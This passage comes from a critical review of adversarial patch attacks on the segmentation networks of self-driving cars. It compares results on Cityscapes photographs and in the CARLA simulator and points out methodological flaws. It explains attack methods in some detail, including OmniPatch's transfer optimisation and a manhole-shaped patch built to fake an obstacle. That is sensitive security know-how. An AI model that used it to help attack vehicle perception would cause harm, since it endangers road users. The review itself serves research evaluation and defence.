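According to the journal version, Mirsky did not clip the patch's pixel values to a realistic range in any of these tests, because he wanted to see how far a patch's influence could reach. The abstract of the 2021 preprint gives the same 93% without this condition. An unclipped patch can be brighter than white or darker than black, which no printer can produce or camera record. If pooling dilutes a patch's effect, such extreme values would also help counteract the dilution. The 93% therefore doesn't estimate how well a realistic patch would work, even one pasted in digitally. Mirsky leaves tests with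 clipped values to future work.

Mirsky's ranking of architectures also conflicts with other results. PSPNet was the least susceptible in his tests, but Nakka and Salzmann found it one of the easiest to attack. His comparison is weak evidence for a ranking because it used only four classes, ten images per model and three minutes of optimisation per image. The attacks also had different goals, and making a model label a car as the background next to it may be easier than making it label part of an open road as a tree.

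### Patches against real-time networks

Nesti and colleagues replaced the pixels outright, kept every colour value in the valid range, and tested three networks fast enough for driving alongside PSPNet. They optimised each patch on 250 Cityscapes training images and tested it on all 500 validation images. Their patches came in three sizes:

- 150 by 300 pixels, or 2.1% of the image
- 200 by 400 pixels, or 3.8%
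- 300 by 600 pixels, or 8.6%

For each size and network, they made one patch with EOT and one without. The EOT patch had to work over the limited range of positions, sizes and noise described earlier, and the other always sat at the exact centre with no changes. The table gives the mIoU with a random patch, an EOT patch and a patch without EOT, in that order.

| Network | No patch | 150 × 300 | 200 × 400 | 300 × 600 |
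|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.38 / 0.28 |
| BiSeNet | 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.45 / 0.39 | 0.61 / 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.19 / 0.05 |
| DDRNet | 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.59 / 0.42 | 0.65 / 0.45 / 0.09 |
| PSPNet | 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.42 / 0.33 | 0.73 / 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.01 / 0.00 |

With the largest EOT patch, PSPNet's mIoU falls to 0.01, compared with 0.67 for a random patch of the same size. Its mean accuracy falls to 0.06, about what a network would score by giving every pixel in the test set the same label, since one of the 19 classes would score 1 and the rest 0. DDRNet holds up much better against the same kind of patch, with its mIoU falling from 0.65 to 0.45.

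The pictures in the supplementary material match the scores. With a 200 by 400 EOT patch, Nesti and colleagues describe PSPNet's output as completely ruined, while the errors in DDRNet and ICNet cover smaller areas close to the patch. BiSeNet falls in between. All three fast networks include some whole-image averaging, which lets a patch affect distant pixels, so the presence of such averaging does not by itself determine how much damage a patch does. The networks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show which part is responsible.

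DDRNet's resistance also depends heavily on how the attacker optimised the patch. Without EOT, the largest patch lowers its score to 0.09, well below ICNet's 0.28, although DDRNet did better than ICNet against EOT patches. A patch can therefore nearly destroy DDRNet's output, at least for one fixed position and appearance. DDRNet holds up better in the EOT test because it is hard to find a single pattern that works across even small changes. A better optimiser might find one that lowers the score below the 0.45 measured in that test.

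The patches made without EOT are the strongest in every column, but Nesti and colleagues note that simple transformations remove their effect, so the EOT figures better indicate how well patches would work on a real road.

### One large patch or two small ones

A street may have several billboards. Rossolini and colleagues tested whether an attacker does better with one patch or with two smaller ones, with nearly the same total area in each comparison. The smaller patches measured 106 by 212, 141 by 282 and 212 by 424 pixels. Two patches of 212 by 424, for instance, cover 179,776 pixels, and the corresponding single patch of 300 by 600 covers 180,000. The single patch stayed near the middle of the image, and the two smaller ones stayed near the middle of the left and right halves.

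These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because Rossolini and colleagues leave out the pixels covered by the patch. Nesti and colleagues don't mention leaving them out, and their random-patch scores for the largest patch are 0.11 to 0.15 lower on the three fast networks, which suggests that they counted every pixel.

The change in scoring makes the optimisation look more effective. The largest EOT patch lowered ICNet's mIoU by 0.22 more than a random patch did in the earlier results, and by 0.32 more in the later ones. Each cell in the table below gives the mIoU with random patches, then with EOT patches, and the difference in brackets.

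| Network | Total patch area | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 2.1% | 0.76 / 0.62 (0.14) | 0.74 / 0.49 (0.25) |
| ICNet | 3.8% | 0.75 / 0.55 (0.20) | 0.72 / 0.38 (0.34) |
| ICNet | 8.6% | 0.75 / 0.43 (0.32) | 0.68 / 0.21 (0.47) |
| BiSeNet | 2.1% | 0.67 / 0.48 (0.19) | 0.64 / 0.50 (0.14) |
| BiSeNet | 3.8% | 0.67 / 0.32 (0.35) | 0.63 / 0.45 (0.18) |
| BiSeNet | 8.6% | 0.65 / 0.22 (0.43) | 0.60 / 0.20 (0.40) |
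| DDRNet | 2.1% | 0.77 / 0.70 (0.07) | 0.75 / 0.60 (0.15) |
| DDRNet | 3.8% | 0.77 / 0.63 (0.14) | 0.73 / 0.55 (0.18) |
| DDRNet | 8.6% | 0.76 / 0.53 (0.23) | 0.72 / 0.35 (0.37) |

Two patches do more damage than one to ICNet and DDRNet at every size. For BiSeNet, one patch does more damage at the small and medium sizes. Its score is 0.48 with one small patch and 0.50 with two, and 0.32 with one medium patch and 0.45 with two. Rossolini and colleagues take this to mean that the size of each patch matters more for BiSeNet than the number of patches.

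BiSeNet is an exception at all three sizes, although the margin at the largest is small. At that size, one optimised patch lowers its score to 0.22, compared with 0.65 for one random patch, a difference of 0.43. Two optimised patches lower it to 0.20, compared with 0.60 for two random patches, a difference of 0.40. The score is slightly lower with two optimised patches than with one because adding a second patch lowers it even when the patches are random.

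The way errors spread may explain this result. In ICNet and DDRNet, the damage tends to stay near the patch, so a second patch elsewhere lets the attacker disrupt a new area. In BiSeNet, the damage from one patch spreads further, and splitting the patch in two may weaken the attack more than the extra location strengthens it. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, for instance by moving the two patches closer together.

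### Making one class disappear

Rossolini and colleagues also ran targeted attacks against single classes. A single patch rarely worked, so they used two patches with the same total area as one 300 by 600 patch.

The first tests used image-specific patches, each optimised and tested on one photograph. The table gives the attacked class's IoU before and after optimisation, averaged over 100 attacks. "Nearest" means nearest-neighbour replacement.

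| Image-specific attack | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to sidewalk | 0.96 → 0.81 | 0.96 → 0.07 | 0.97 → 0.00 |
| Sidewalk to nearest | 0.77 → 0.12 | 0.78 → 0.47 | 0.84 → 0.08 |
| Pedestrian to nearest | 0.48 → 0.19 | 0.56 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.26 |
| Car to nearest | 0.86 → 0.45 | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.90 → 0.30 |

DDRNet resisted the untargeted EOT patches best, but here it fails to identify any of the road. ICNet still identifies most of the road but misses most of the sidewalk. A single robustness ranking would not show these differences.

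A poster has to work across many images, so the team also optimised universal patches for three of the same goals and tested each on the whole validation set.

| Universal attack | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to sidewalk | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.37 | 0.98 → 0.12 |
| Sidewalk to nearest | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.52 |
| Pedestrian to nearest | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

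The road attack on DDRNet still works after the change, and the team considers it the only universal targeted attack that performs well. The pedestrian attack on the same network has almost no effect, with the IoU going from 0.89 to 0.88. Rossolini and colleagues point out that pedestrians vary in position and appearance from image to image, so one fixed pattern has to remove objects whose positions aren't known in advance. Road fills much the same part of nearly every Cityscapes image, so a universal patch can push the predictions for that whole area towards sidewalk.

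The drop in road IoU shows that the network stopped labelling road as road, but not how much of it became sidewalk or whether the other classes kept their labels. An attack that corrupted the entire output would also bring road IoU close to zero. And since large objects count for more in IoU, the patch could have erased a few distant people even with a pedestrian score of 0.88.

### Position in the image and newer networks

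In the single-patch tests, the range of positions was so narrow that a patch at its original size always covered or touched the middle of the image. The largest patch spanned 29% of the image's width and height. On a real street, this would be a huge sign hanging over the road ahead, not a roadside billboard.

The two-patch tests are closer to real street conditions because the patches sat about a quarter of the way in from each side, though they still faced the camera squarely at mid-height. Nakka and Salzmann's results on distance and Mirsky's results for patches near the corner suggest that a patch would do less harm if it were further from what it is meant to affect. How much less would depend on the network, because a network that averages over the whole image may be almost as easy to attack with a patch at the edge.

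The networks in these comparisons are also old; the newest, DDRNet, dates from 2021. Shekhar and colleagues optimised a patch with full access to PIDNet-L, a newer real-time network, and showed that it changed labels on pixels it did not cover. *OmniPatch* (2026) extends patch attacks to vision transformers, which use attention to combine information from across an image, but its main aim is a patch that transfers between transformers and convolutional networks. The older results give no reason to expect attention alone to protect a network. PSANet and DANet both let each location draw on all the others, and the universal patterns of Nakka and Salzmann still damaged their predictions.

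## Tests on models the attacker has not seen

An outsider seldom has the weights of a particular car's network, and so would have to optimise the patch on a public model, called a surrogate. White-box results are evidence of a threat from outsiders only to the extent that these patches transfer to the car's network.

Early studies disagreed about whether attacks transfer between segmentation models. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) found that transfer "rarely appears", possibly because each model captures spatial context differently. *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (2021) found that attacks can transfer easily with a method designed around the structure of segmentation networks. Both papers studied noise added to the image file rather than patches.

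### Seven patches on seven models

Shekhar and colleagues ran the most direct test with patches. They optimised one patch on each of seven models trained on Cityscapes, using the correct-pixels-only loss and random image changes described earlier. Each patch measured 200 by 200 pixels, or 1.9% of the image. They then pasted each patch at the centre of the validation images and tested all seven models on the patched images.

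Three of the seven models are the small, medium and large versions (S, M and L) of PIDNet (Xu, Xiong and Bhattacharyya, 2022), which has separate branches for detail, context and object boundaries. The others are ICNet, BiSeNetV1 (the original BiSeNet), BiSeNetV2 and SegFormer. SegFormer is a vision transformer and the only one too slow to count as real-time.

The last column below gives the lowest mIoU that each model reached with any of the six patches optimised on other models.

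| Model | Random patch | Its own patch | Worst of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 0.8996 | 0.7914 | 0.8982 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.8619 | 0.7316 | 0.8613 |
| PIDNet-S | 0.8652 | 0.7791 | 0.8629 |
| ICNet | 0.6555 | 0.6204 | 0.6538 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.7110 | 0.6505 | 0.7115 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.6844 | 0.2991 | 0.6844 |
| SegFormer | 0.8118 | 0.4491 | 0.8097 |

A patch could greatly lower the score of the model it was made for. BiSeNetV2's score fell from 0.68 to 0.30 and SegFormer's from 0.81 to 0.45, though ICNet's fell only from 0.66 to 0.62. The patches had almost no effect on other models. Across the 42 combinations of a patch with a model it was not made for, the largest fall compared with a random patch was 0.0023, and in 13 of them the score rose slightly.

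Some of these combinations are a weak test of transfer. The ICNet patch barely affects ICNet itself, so it is unlikely to affect other models. The BiSeNetV2 and SegFormer patches are a better test because they are strong on their own models, but they don't transfer either. A shared design doesn't help transfer much. PIDNet-S and PIDNet-M have the same three branches and the same kind of context module, yet the PIDNet-S patch lowers PIDNet-M's score by only 0.0004.

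One explanation is that the optimisation fits the patch to a single set of weights. Many patterns might raise the loss on PIDNet-S, and nothing in the procedure favours one that would also raise it on PIDNet-M. If this is right, the near-zero figures apply to patches optimised on one model and do not show what an attacker could achieve by optimising for transfer.

In at least one study, transfer was well above zero. *SwitchPatch* (2025), which describes patches whose goal the attacker can switch, tested attacks on DeepLabV3, a convolutional network, and on two transformers, SegFormer and SETR. Attacks made on one transformer succeeded on the other 47% to 60% of the time, depending on the scenario. Between DeepLabV3 and the transformers, the rate was 19% to 39% in either direction. These rates measure success at a chosen goal, so they can't be compared with drops in mIoU, but they suggest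 that patches transfer better between models with similar architectures.

### Local and distant damage

Shekhar and colleagues also compared where the errors appear. In the examples shown, errors on the convolutional models stay mostly around the patch. For instance, the PIDNet-L patch makes the model label a block in the middle of the road as sidewalk. Errors on SegFormer spread much further, and the model labels sky and vegetation at the left and top of the picture as building. The team attributes this wider spread to the transformer's attention mechanism.

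This evidence comes from four photographs. The convolutional models shown are PIDNet-L, ICNet and BiSeNetV1, but not BiSeNetV2, whose mIoU fell the most, by 0.39. A patch covering 1.9% of the image probably could not cause a fall that large if it affected only the area nearby. PSPNet is also convolutional, and in the white-box tests a patch near the middle ruined its whole output. The damage was therefore shown to be local only in these three networks, and probably depends on how each one gathers context.

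A larger comparison does find transformers, as a group, highly vulnerable to attack and convolutional models more robust. In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026) attacked 14 segmentation models on Cityscapes with full access to each. They changed pixels by a limited amount within a chosen region and measured the errors inside and outside it. The transformers were more robust than the convolutional models to natural disturbances, such as noise or bad weather in part of the image.

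Their method gives the attacker several attempts. Each new attempt concentrates on the pixels the network still classifies correctly, and a pixel counts as wrong if the network misclassified it in any attempt. This is a reasonable way to look for a network's weak points, but it overstates what one poster could do, because the errors come from several patterns that can't all be on the same surface at once.

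### How OmniPatch optimises for transfer

*OmniPatch*, a workshop paper by Aarush Aggarwal and three colleagues, directly optimises its patch to transfer to unseen models, using SegFormer and PIDNet-S as surrogates. The optimisation starts with SegFormer, on the theory that transformers are easier to disrupt.

The method begins by choosing where to put the patch. SegFormer gives each pixel of a clean image a probability p_c for every class c. From these, the method calculates the pixel's normalised entropy,

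H = −(1 / log C) · Σ p_c log p_c,

where C is the number of classes. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it considers all classes equally likely. Averaged over the dataset, the entropy is highest for poles. The method therefore takes the region that SegFormer labels as pole, widens it by a few pixels, keeps the most uncertain fifth of the possible positions, and picks one of these at random as the patch's centre. If an image has no suitable pole, the patch goes in a random place.

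For the first 10 epochs, the method trains the patch on SegFormer alone. The loss is a weighted cross-entropy that is supposed to concentrate on the pixels SegFormer gets right. (The printed equation and setting do the reverse, with a weight of 0.3 on correct pixels and 0.7 on wrong ones, so one of them is presumably a misprint.)

PIDNet-S joins for another 10 epochs. For each pixel, the method now measures how far the patch has moved the model's output, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the set of class probabilities without the patch, Q the set with it, and M their average, then

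JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Pixels with an above-average divergence get a weight of 0.7 in the loss, and the rest get 0.3. The idea is to push hardest where the patch is already having an effect.

Two such different models often pull the patch in different directions. If making a patch pixel redder raises SegFormer's loss and lowers PIDNet-S's by the same amount, the two gradients cancel and the pixel doesn't change. *OmniPatch* handles this with gradient alignment, an extra term based on the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

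L_align = −cos(g_SegFormer, g_PIDNet-S).

The term is −1 when the gradients point the same way and +1 when they are opposed, so keeping it low steers the optimisation towards patterns that degrade both models. Three smaller terms are used throughout to draw SegFormer's attention to the patch, break up the boundaries between predicted regions, and keep the patch smooth. The method also applies EOT to the patch itself, varying its scale, rotation and position, which Shekhar and colleagues did not do.

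### How much of the effect is transfer

*OmniPatch* reports drops in mIoU on all six models it tests, but two of them, PIDNet-S and SegFormer, were the surrogates. Only four models were unseen, and two of those are larger versions of PIDNet-S. For one of these, PIDNet-L, mIoU falls from 0.90 to 0.75 with the patch in the chosen position.

The table gives scores for a random patch and for the optimised patch in two positions. The centre scores come from the paper's comparison of placements.

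| Model | Role | No patch | Random patch | OmniPatch, centre | OmniPatch, uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | Surrogate | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.730 |
| SegFormer | Surrogate | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.731 | 0.678 |
| PIDNet-M | Unseen | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.739 |
| PIDNet-L | Unseen | 0.904 | 0.900 | 0.855 | 0.753 |
| BiSeNetV1 | Unseen | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.669 | 0.641 |
| BiSeNetV2 | Unseen | 0.691 | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.604 |

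Much of the effect depends on position. For PIDNet-L, the optimised patch at the centre scores 0.045 below the random patch, and moving it to the uncertain region lowers the score by another 0.102. The second drop might have little to do with the pattern, since any patch might do more harm there. A 200-pixel square over a pole hides the pole and whatever stands next to it, often other thin objects such as signs. These belong to classes with few pixels, where losing a few pixels lowers mIoU a lot.

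*OmniPatch* doesn't report the obvious control, a random patch in the same place as its adversarial patch. It doesn't say where its random patch was, but it was probably in the centre, because the scores for four of the five convolutional models match those of Shekhar and colleagues for a centred random patch to about 0.0001. The published comparison therefore seems to change both the pattern and the position of the patch.

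The OmniPatch paper has the same problem with its baseline, the PIDNet-S patch of Shekhar and colleagues. The baseline scores are identical to those in the earlier study, which optimised and tested the patch at the centre of the image. PIDNet-L scores 0.898 with the baseline patch at the centre and 0.753 with OmniPatch over a pole, so the two scores differ in patch position as well as in the patch used.

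In attacks on image classifiers, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) found that using a segmentation map to choose a patch's location raised the success rate by 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed placement.

If the scores include the pixels the patch covers, a patch over a pole also lowers the score simply by hiding part of the pole. Shekhar and colleagues appear to exclude these pixels, because they separate them from the pixels on which they expect mIoU to fall. *OmniPatch* doesn't state whether it includes them, but its random patch lowers PIDNet-L's score by only 0.004, which would be surprisingly little if the hidden pixels counted. Excluding them still wouldn't replace the missing control, because hiding part of an object can confuse the network about the part that remains visible.

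The centre scores are the fairest evidence of transfer, assuming the random patch was at the centre. The four unseen models lose between 0.037 and 0.045 there, which is modest but at least 16 times the largest cross-model effect that Shekhar and colleagues found. The BiSeNets lose about as much as the larger PIDNets, so the family connection doesn't explain the losses. PIDNet-S loses only 0.036, less than half of what it lost to the patch made specifically for it in the same position. OmniPatch seems to trade some strength on its own surrogates for strength on other models.

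Gradient alignment accounts for part of the result. Without it, the four unseen models score 0.022 to 0.034 higher in the uncertain region. For each model, this difference is smaller than the gain from moving the patch to that region. The reported comparisons don't include a patch trained on only one of the surrogates with everything else unchanged, so they don't isolate the transformer's contribution.

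*TransPatch* (2026), an earlier version from the same student group, DSG IITR, used a similar method and had a smaller effect, lowering PIDNet-L's score from 0.900 to 0.845. Enlarging OmniPatch from 1.9% to 7.6% of the image lowers PIDNet-L's score to 0.65 and BiSeNetV2's to 0.50, though again there is no random patch of that size for comparison.

Neither Shekhar and colleagues nor *OmniPatch* tested a printed patch, and OmniPatch's placement would be hard to reproduce with one. The method chooses a new position for every photograph, but a poster stays on one wall. The patch also always fills the same number of pixels, whereas the number a poster fills would change with its distance from the car. An attacker could still use the uncertainty map to choose between available surfaces, but would have to accept the chosen surface's position and size in the camera's view.

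### Whether the networks had already seen the test images

The PIDNet scores in both papers are suspiciously high. *PIDNet* reports validation scores of 0.788 for the small model, 0.801 for the medium one and 0.809 for the large one. *OmniPatch* reports 0.870, 0.868 and 0.904 for the same models without a patch. Shekhar and colleagues don't list clean scores, but their large model scores 0.900 with a random patch in view, 0.09 above its clean score in *PIDNet*.

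A likely explanation is that the evaluation used weights already trained on the 500 validation images and their correct labels. *PIDNet* retrained its models on the training and validation images together before submitting results to the Cityscapes benchmark, which is normal practice when the score comes from a third set of images. Its code repository offers weights trained without the validation images, labelled "val", and with them, labelled "test". The example command for running PIDNet-L on a user's own pictures loads the "test" version, so it would be easy to use those weights by mistake.

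A more generous mIoU calculation could also raise the scores, but it should raise other models' scores too. The two BiSeNets score 0.715 and 0.691 in *OmniPatch*, below the 0.748 and 0.758 that the PIDNet paper lists for versions of those networks. The inflation seems to affect only the PIDNets, which makes the weights the better explanation, although neither attack paper specifies which version it used.

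If the networks had seen the images, the patch results for the PIDNets are hard to interpret. The tests may understate the danger, because a network may be more confident on images it has memorised and so harder to fool. Or they may overstate it, because some of the lost accuracy may have come from memorisation and would not have been there on a new street. PIDNet-L's score of 0.75 with OmniPatch in view is 0.15 below 0.90, but only 0.06 below the 0.81 that its designers report. Repeating the tests with the "val" weights would resolve the uncertainty. Until then, the BiSeNet results are safer evidence that a patch can transfer to an unseen real-time network. The loss in those tests was about 0.04 with the patch at the image centre.

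## Tests in a driving simulator

A patch rendered in CARLA stays fixed to its billboard and takes on the perspective and light of the scene, unlike a patch pasted onto a photograph. The experimenter can also repeat the same drive with a different patch, which is hardly possible on a real street because light and traffic keep changing.

### Three billboards in one town

Nesti and colleagues edited Town01, one of CARLA's built-in maps, to add three billboards beside the road. For each billboard, they placed the car at random points nearby and recorded 150 images for optimising patches and 100 for testing, with no patch on the billboard. They always used the simulator's cloudy noon weather setting. Each patch measured 3.75 by 7.5 metres, almost the size of the billboard.

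The team compared a random patch with three optimised patches. One was made without EOT, one with EOT, and the third was scene-specific, meaning the software calculated the billboard's exact position in every training image. They imported each finished patch into the simulator as a decal, an image stuck to a surface, and then rendered the test views. The three networks were fine-tuned versions of those in the Cityscapes tests. All scores are mIoU.

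| Network | Site | No patch | Random | Without EOT | EOT | Scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| ICNet | 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| ICNet | 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| BiSeNet | 1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BiSeNet | 2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| BiSeNet | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
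| DDRNet | 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| DDRNet | 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| DDRNet | 3 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The patches made without EOT have almost no effect. They never score more than 0.02 below a random patch, and they score the same in six of the nine rows. On Cityscapes they were the strongest patches, but only because they appeared in exactly the position and form the team had optimised them for.

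The other two kinds do have an effect, but it is usually small. Averaged over the nine rows, the network scores 0.05 lower with the EOT patch than with the random patch, and 0.06 lower with the scene-specific patch. Differences of 0.01 probably mean little, since in two rows the network scores 0.01 higher with a random patch than with no patch.

The damage also varies a lot from site to site. The scene-specific patch takes BiSeNet from 0.44 to 0.31 at site 1, but only from 0.47 to 0.45 at site 3, although BiSeNet's score without a patch is 0.47 at both. DDRNet's score drops most at site 2, where BiSeNet's hardly drops. BiSeNet would therefore look much weaker than DDRNet in a test at site 1 alone, but much stronger in a test at site 2 alone.

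Nesti and colleagues say that the scene-specific attack beats EOT in almost all combinations of site and network. Their rounded mIoU scores don't really support this, since the scene-specific patch does better in four rows, ties in four and does slightly worse in one. Nesti and colleagues attribute the similar results at site 3 to the billboard's angle. They describe the billboard as almost perpendicular to the camera plane, which would make it edge-on, but presumably mean that it faces the camera. EOT's unslanted training patches are then already close to what the camera records.

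### Why the effect is smaller than on photographs

On Cityscapes, a 200 by 400 pixel EOT patch lowered the three networks' scores by 0.12 to 0.32 more than a random patch did. The effect was smaller in CARLA partly because the patch takes up less of the image at a distance. Seen face-on, it fills about 3.5% of the image at 20 metres, close to the 3.8% of the Cityscapes patch, but only 0.6% at 50 metres. When Nesti and colleagues varied the patch's physical size, larger patches worked better at all three sites. The simulated patch also stands beside the road, whereas the Cityscapes patch was near the middle of the image.

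ICNet loses only 0.03 on average over the 100 views at site 1, but in some close-up views, parts of the sidewalk disappear from its output. Nesti and colleagues consider this a possible safety threat. BiSeNet's errors at the same site cover larger areas and extend further from the billboard.

Patches optimised on one network had practically no effect on another. In all 36 such tests, which covered both EOT and scene-specific patches, the score was at most 0.01 lower than with a random patch. The team's 200 by 400 pixel patches transferred somewhat when pasted onto Cityscapes photographs, where they lowered the scores of networks they weren't made for by between 0.02 and 0.09. This transfer seems to disappear when the patch is placed on a billboard.

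### Two billboards

Rossolini and colleagues built a second version of each site with two billboards. Each patch measured the full 3.75 by 7.5 metres, so the total patch area doubled, whereas on Cityscapes they had kept it about equal between one-patch and two-patch attacks. They used two full-size patches because single patches had performed poorly. The table gives mIoU with two random, two EOT and two scene-specific patches.

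| Network | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.43 / 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.61 / 0.54 |
| BiSeNet | 0.39 / 0.37 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.42 |
| DDRNet | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.66 / 0.66 / 0.58 |

With two scene-specific patches, every network scores lower at every site than it did with one, and the average falls from 0.51 to 0.46. Most of this drop has little to do with the optimisation, although Rossolini and colleagues describe it as a large improvement in the attack. The average with random patches falls too, by nearly 0.04. The gap between random and scene-specific patches, which measures what the optimisation contributes, grows only from 0.057 to 0.072, even though the attacker has twice the surface. This gain may also partly reflect a change of scene, because the two-billboard images come from a separate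 set of views.

The evidence for scene-specific placement is much stronger with two billboards than with one, because it beats EOT in all nine combinations. Two EOT patches score on average only 0.01 below two random ones, a smaller reduction than a single EOT patch achieved. This may be because patches optimised together come to rely on each other's position, and EOT's random placement prepares them for positions that the real pair of billboards never takes.

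### How far to trust the scores

After fine-tuning on 600 images, ICNet scored 0.70 and DDRNet 0.72 on validation images from around the town, but BiSeNet scored only 0.47. Nesti and colleagues blame the networks' weaker results in CARLA partly on the simulator's limited realism. CARLA's images have no camera noise, so the team added some during fine-tuning. The networks also overfitted to road, sidewalk, sky and vegetation because those classes fill so much of each image, so the team cut their weight in the training loss to 0.01.

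Some of the shortfall arises because the team scored all the Cityscapes classes, including some that never appear in the simulated scenes and usually score zero. If six of the 19 classes were missing, a perfect network would reach only 13/19, or 0.68. Missing classes also shrink the measured damage, because a class already at zero can't fall further. In this example, an average loss of 0.09 on the classes that do appear would be measured as 0.06. Correcting for that difference would not close the gap with Cityscapes.

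The CARLA scores also count the pixels of the patch itself, which Rossolini and colleagues left out on Cityscapes. In the simulator, the correct label for those pixels is the billboard's label, so a network can get them right with a random patch and wrong with an optimised one. If a billboard made up most of its class at a site, mislabelling it could lower the mIoU by up to 1/19, or 0.05, which is about the size of the average effect. The attack's loss ignores the patch's pixels, so the patch isn't optimised to cause such errors, but the published scores don't rule them out. Part of the small effect may therefore come from mislabelling the billboard, which matters much less to a driver than mislabelling the road.

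In other respects the tests favour the attacker, who knows the network's weights, has a huge billboard, and optimises the patch with the same site, weather and graphics software as in the test. The average loss is still only about 0.06, which is fairly good evidence that these networks are hard to disrupt from a single roadside billboard, at least with this method.

### A patch disguised as a manhole cover

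Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Manhole*, put the patch on the road. The attacker aims to make the car detect a nonexistent obstacle, so that it stops or changes course. The same patch attacks both DDRNet, which segments the image, and MonoDepth2, which estimates the depth of each pixel from a single image.

To place the patch, the method uses the simulator's depth image, which gives the true distance d of every pixel (u, v). It then runs the billboard projection in reverse to find the point on the street that the pixel shows:

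X = d · (u − c_x)/f_x, Y = d · (v − c_y)/f_y, Z = d,

where f_x and f_y are the horizontal and vertical focal lengths. If (X, Z), the position to the side and ahead, falls inside the square that the patch occupies on the ground, the pixel takes the patch's colour at that point.

Three losses, all computed only on the pixels under the patch, push the networks towards the false obstacle. With D for the depth network's disparity, which is high for near objects, and p for DDRNet's class probabilities, they are

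L_depth = −log D, L_not-road = −log(1 − p_road), L_obstacle = −log max p_c,

where c runs over classes such as wall, person and vehicle. The first makes the patch look close, the second stops the network from calling it road, and the third steers the label towards something a car must not drive over.

Another term in the loss makes the patch look ordinary. A neural network extracts visual features from the patch and from a set of real manhole pictures, and the term measures the distance between the patch's features and those of the closest picture. This disguise barely weakens the attack. In a test with random changes of brightness and contrast, removing it raised the segmentation success rate only from 97% to 98%.

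The team recorded 2,656 images in seven CARLA towns and used a fifth of them for testing. They pasted the patch into these images with the ground mapping. In a separate test, they placed it in the simulator as a manhole cover and filmed the view from an approaching car. The table gives averages for the pasted patch but the highest values during the approach for the rendered one, which makes the rendered patch look more effective by comparison.

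| Measure | Pasted, average | Rendered, peak |
|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated distance | 43% | 45% |
| Road area with a large distance error, relative to patch area | 2.34 | 1.66 |
| Patch pixels no longer labelled road | 96% | 75% |
| Road area with a wrong label, relative to patch area | 1.02 | 0.78 |

The 96% isn't comparable to the mIoU losses from the billboards, because it measures errors on the patch, while Nesti and colleagues try to cause errors everywhere else. On DDRNet, the wrongly labelled area was about as large as the patch, so the attack in effect added one manhole-sized obstacle and left the labels on the rest of the road intact. On ICNet, the errors covered up to three times the patch's area.

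The same difference undermines the comparison with earlier work. Suryanto and colleagues ran the code of Nesti and colleagues in their own setting, and the resulting patch changed the model's predictions for only 40% of the pixels under it. But Nesti and colleagues' method deliberately leaves those pixels out of its loss. When all the road pixels with changed predictions are counted, the affected area was 0.95 times the area of the patch, nearly the same ratio as for the manhole.

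Accurate placement was by far the most important part of the design. Replacing the ground mapping with random shifts and perspective changes cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 1%. Optimising the patch at one fixed position gave a success rate of 27%.

The attack's main weakness is its short range. In the rendered approach, the patch began to affect segmentation at 2.2 metres from the camera and depth at 2.4 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 2.2 metres in 0.16 seconds, which is far too short a time to brake for the false obstacle. At 10 km/h it would take 0.8 seconds, so a car moving slowly through a car park might react. The range is probably short because the optimisation placed the patch only between 1.8 and 2.6 metres away. A patch optimised for longer distances might take effect from farther away, but it would cover far fewer pixels in the image.

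### A common set of tests

These studies use different towns, surfaces, patch sizes and scores, so their attacks can't be ranked against each other. *CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) released a tool that generates patch-attack datasets using a fixed procedure. It covers semantic segmentation, depth estimation and two kinds of object detection. The patch goes on a roadside billboard, with an optional second billboard, or on the back of a truck in front of the car.

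Configuration files set the billboard's position, the area where the car and other traffic can appear, and the random seed, so another team can recreate the same scenes. For each image, the software clears the street, places the car and traffic, and saves the picture with its correct labels. The labels use the formats of established datasets (Cityscapes for segmentation), so researchers can reuse existing evaluation code. The tool also stores the exact positions of the camera and billboard, so it can identify the patch's pixels. This would make it easy to report scores with and without those pixels.

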